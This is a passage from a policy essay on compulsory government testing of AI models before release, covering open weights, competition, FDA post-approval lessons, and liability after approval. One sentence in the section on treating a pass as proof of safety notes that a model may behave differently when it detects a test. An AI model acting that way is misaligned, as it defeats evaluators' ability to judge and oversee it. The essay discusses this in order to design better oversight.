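A testing requirement would work much less well for weights that anyone can download. A regulator could stop American cloud companies from offering an untested model, but it could hardly stop someone from copying the weights from a foreign website. American testing would not stop foreign open-weight models from catching up with Astra's hacking skills, although it could show defenders what to expect.

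The argument about competition depends largely on how long testing takes. An American company might lose a few weeks of sales during a 30-day review, but it could keep improving its next model in the meantime. The argument is stronger against limits on training or internal use, which would slow development itself. Amodei's answer is to deny China advanced chips while democracies agree on common rules. Schiff argues that without common safeguards, more careful companies will fall behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A compulsory test would at least put every company selling in the United States under the same rule.

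### Treating a pass as proof of safety

A government approval could make people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. A model may fail too rarely for a test to catch the problem, or behave differently when it detects a test. Even careful approval systems miss many problems. Of the 222 drugs and biological medicines that Downing and colleagues studied, 32% later had a significant safety problem, such as a serious new warning. The FDA withdrew only three of them, so most remained useful once doctors knew more about them.

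The FDA learned of these problems because it keeps collecting reports after approval. An AI regulator would need incident reports and the power to reopen a decision, as well as a test before release. Changing the test regularly would also help. Amodei writes that a fixed list of requirements in Anthropic's own safety policy tends to take up most of the effort and miss some of the biggest risks. The quarterly test updates are one of the best features of Hassabis's plan.

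Approval can also weaken the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug warning label that the FDA had approved. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had written the two laws differently. If Congress requires AI models to pass a test, it should state whether a developer that passes can still be sued.

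SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. OpenAI also opposes a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI states this only as a principle. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much care is enough, and whether a model's test results count in the developer's favour.
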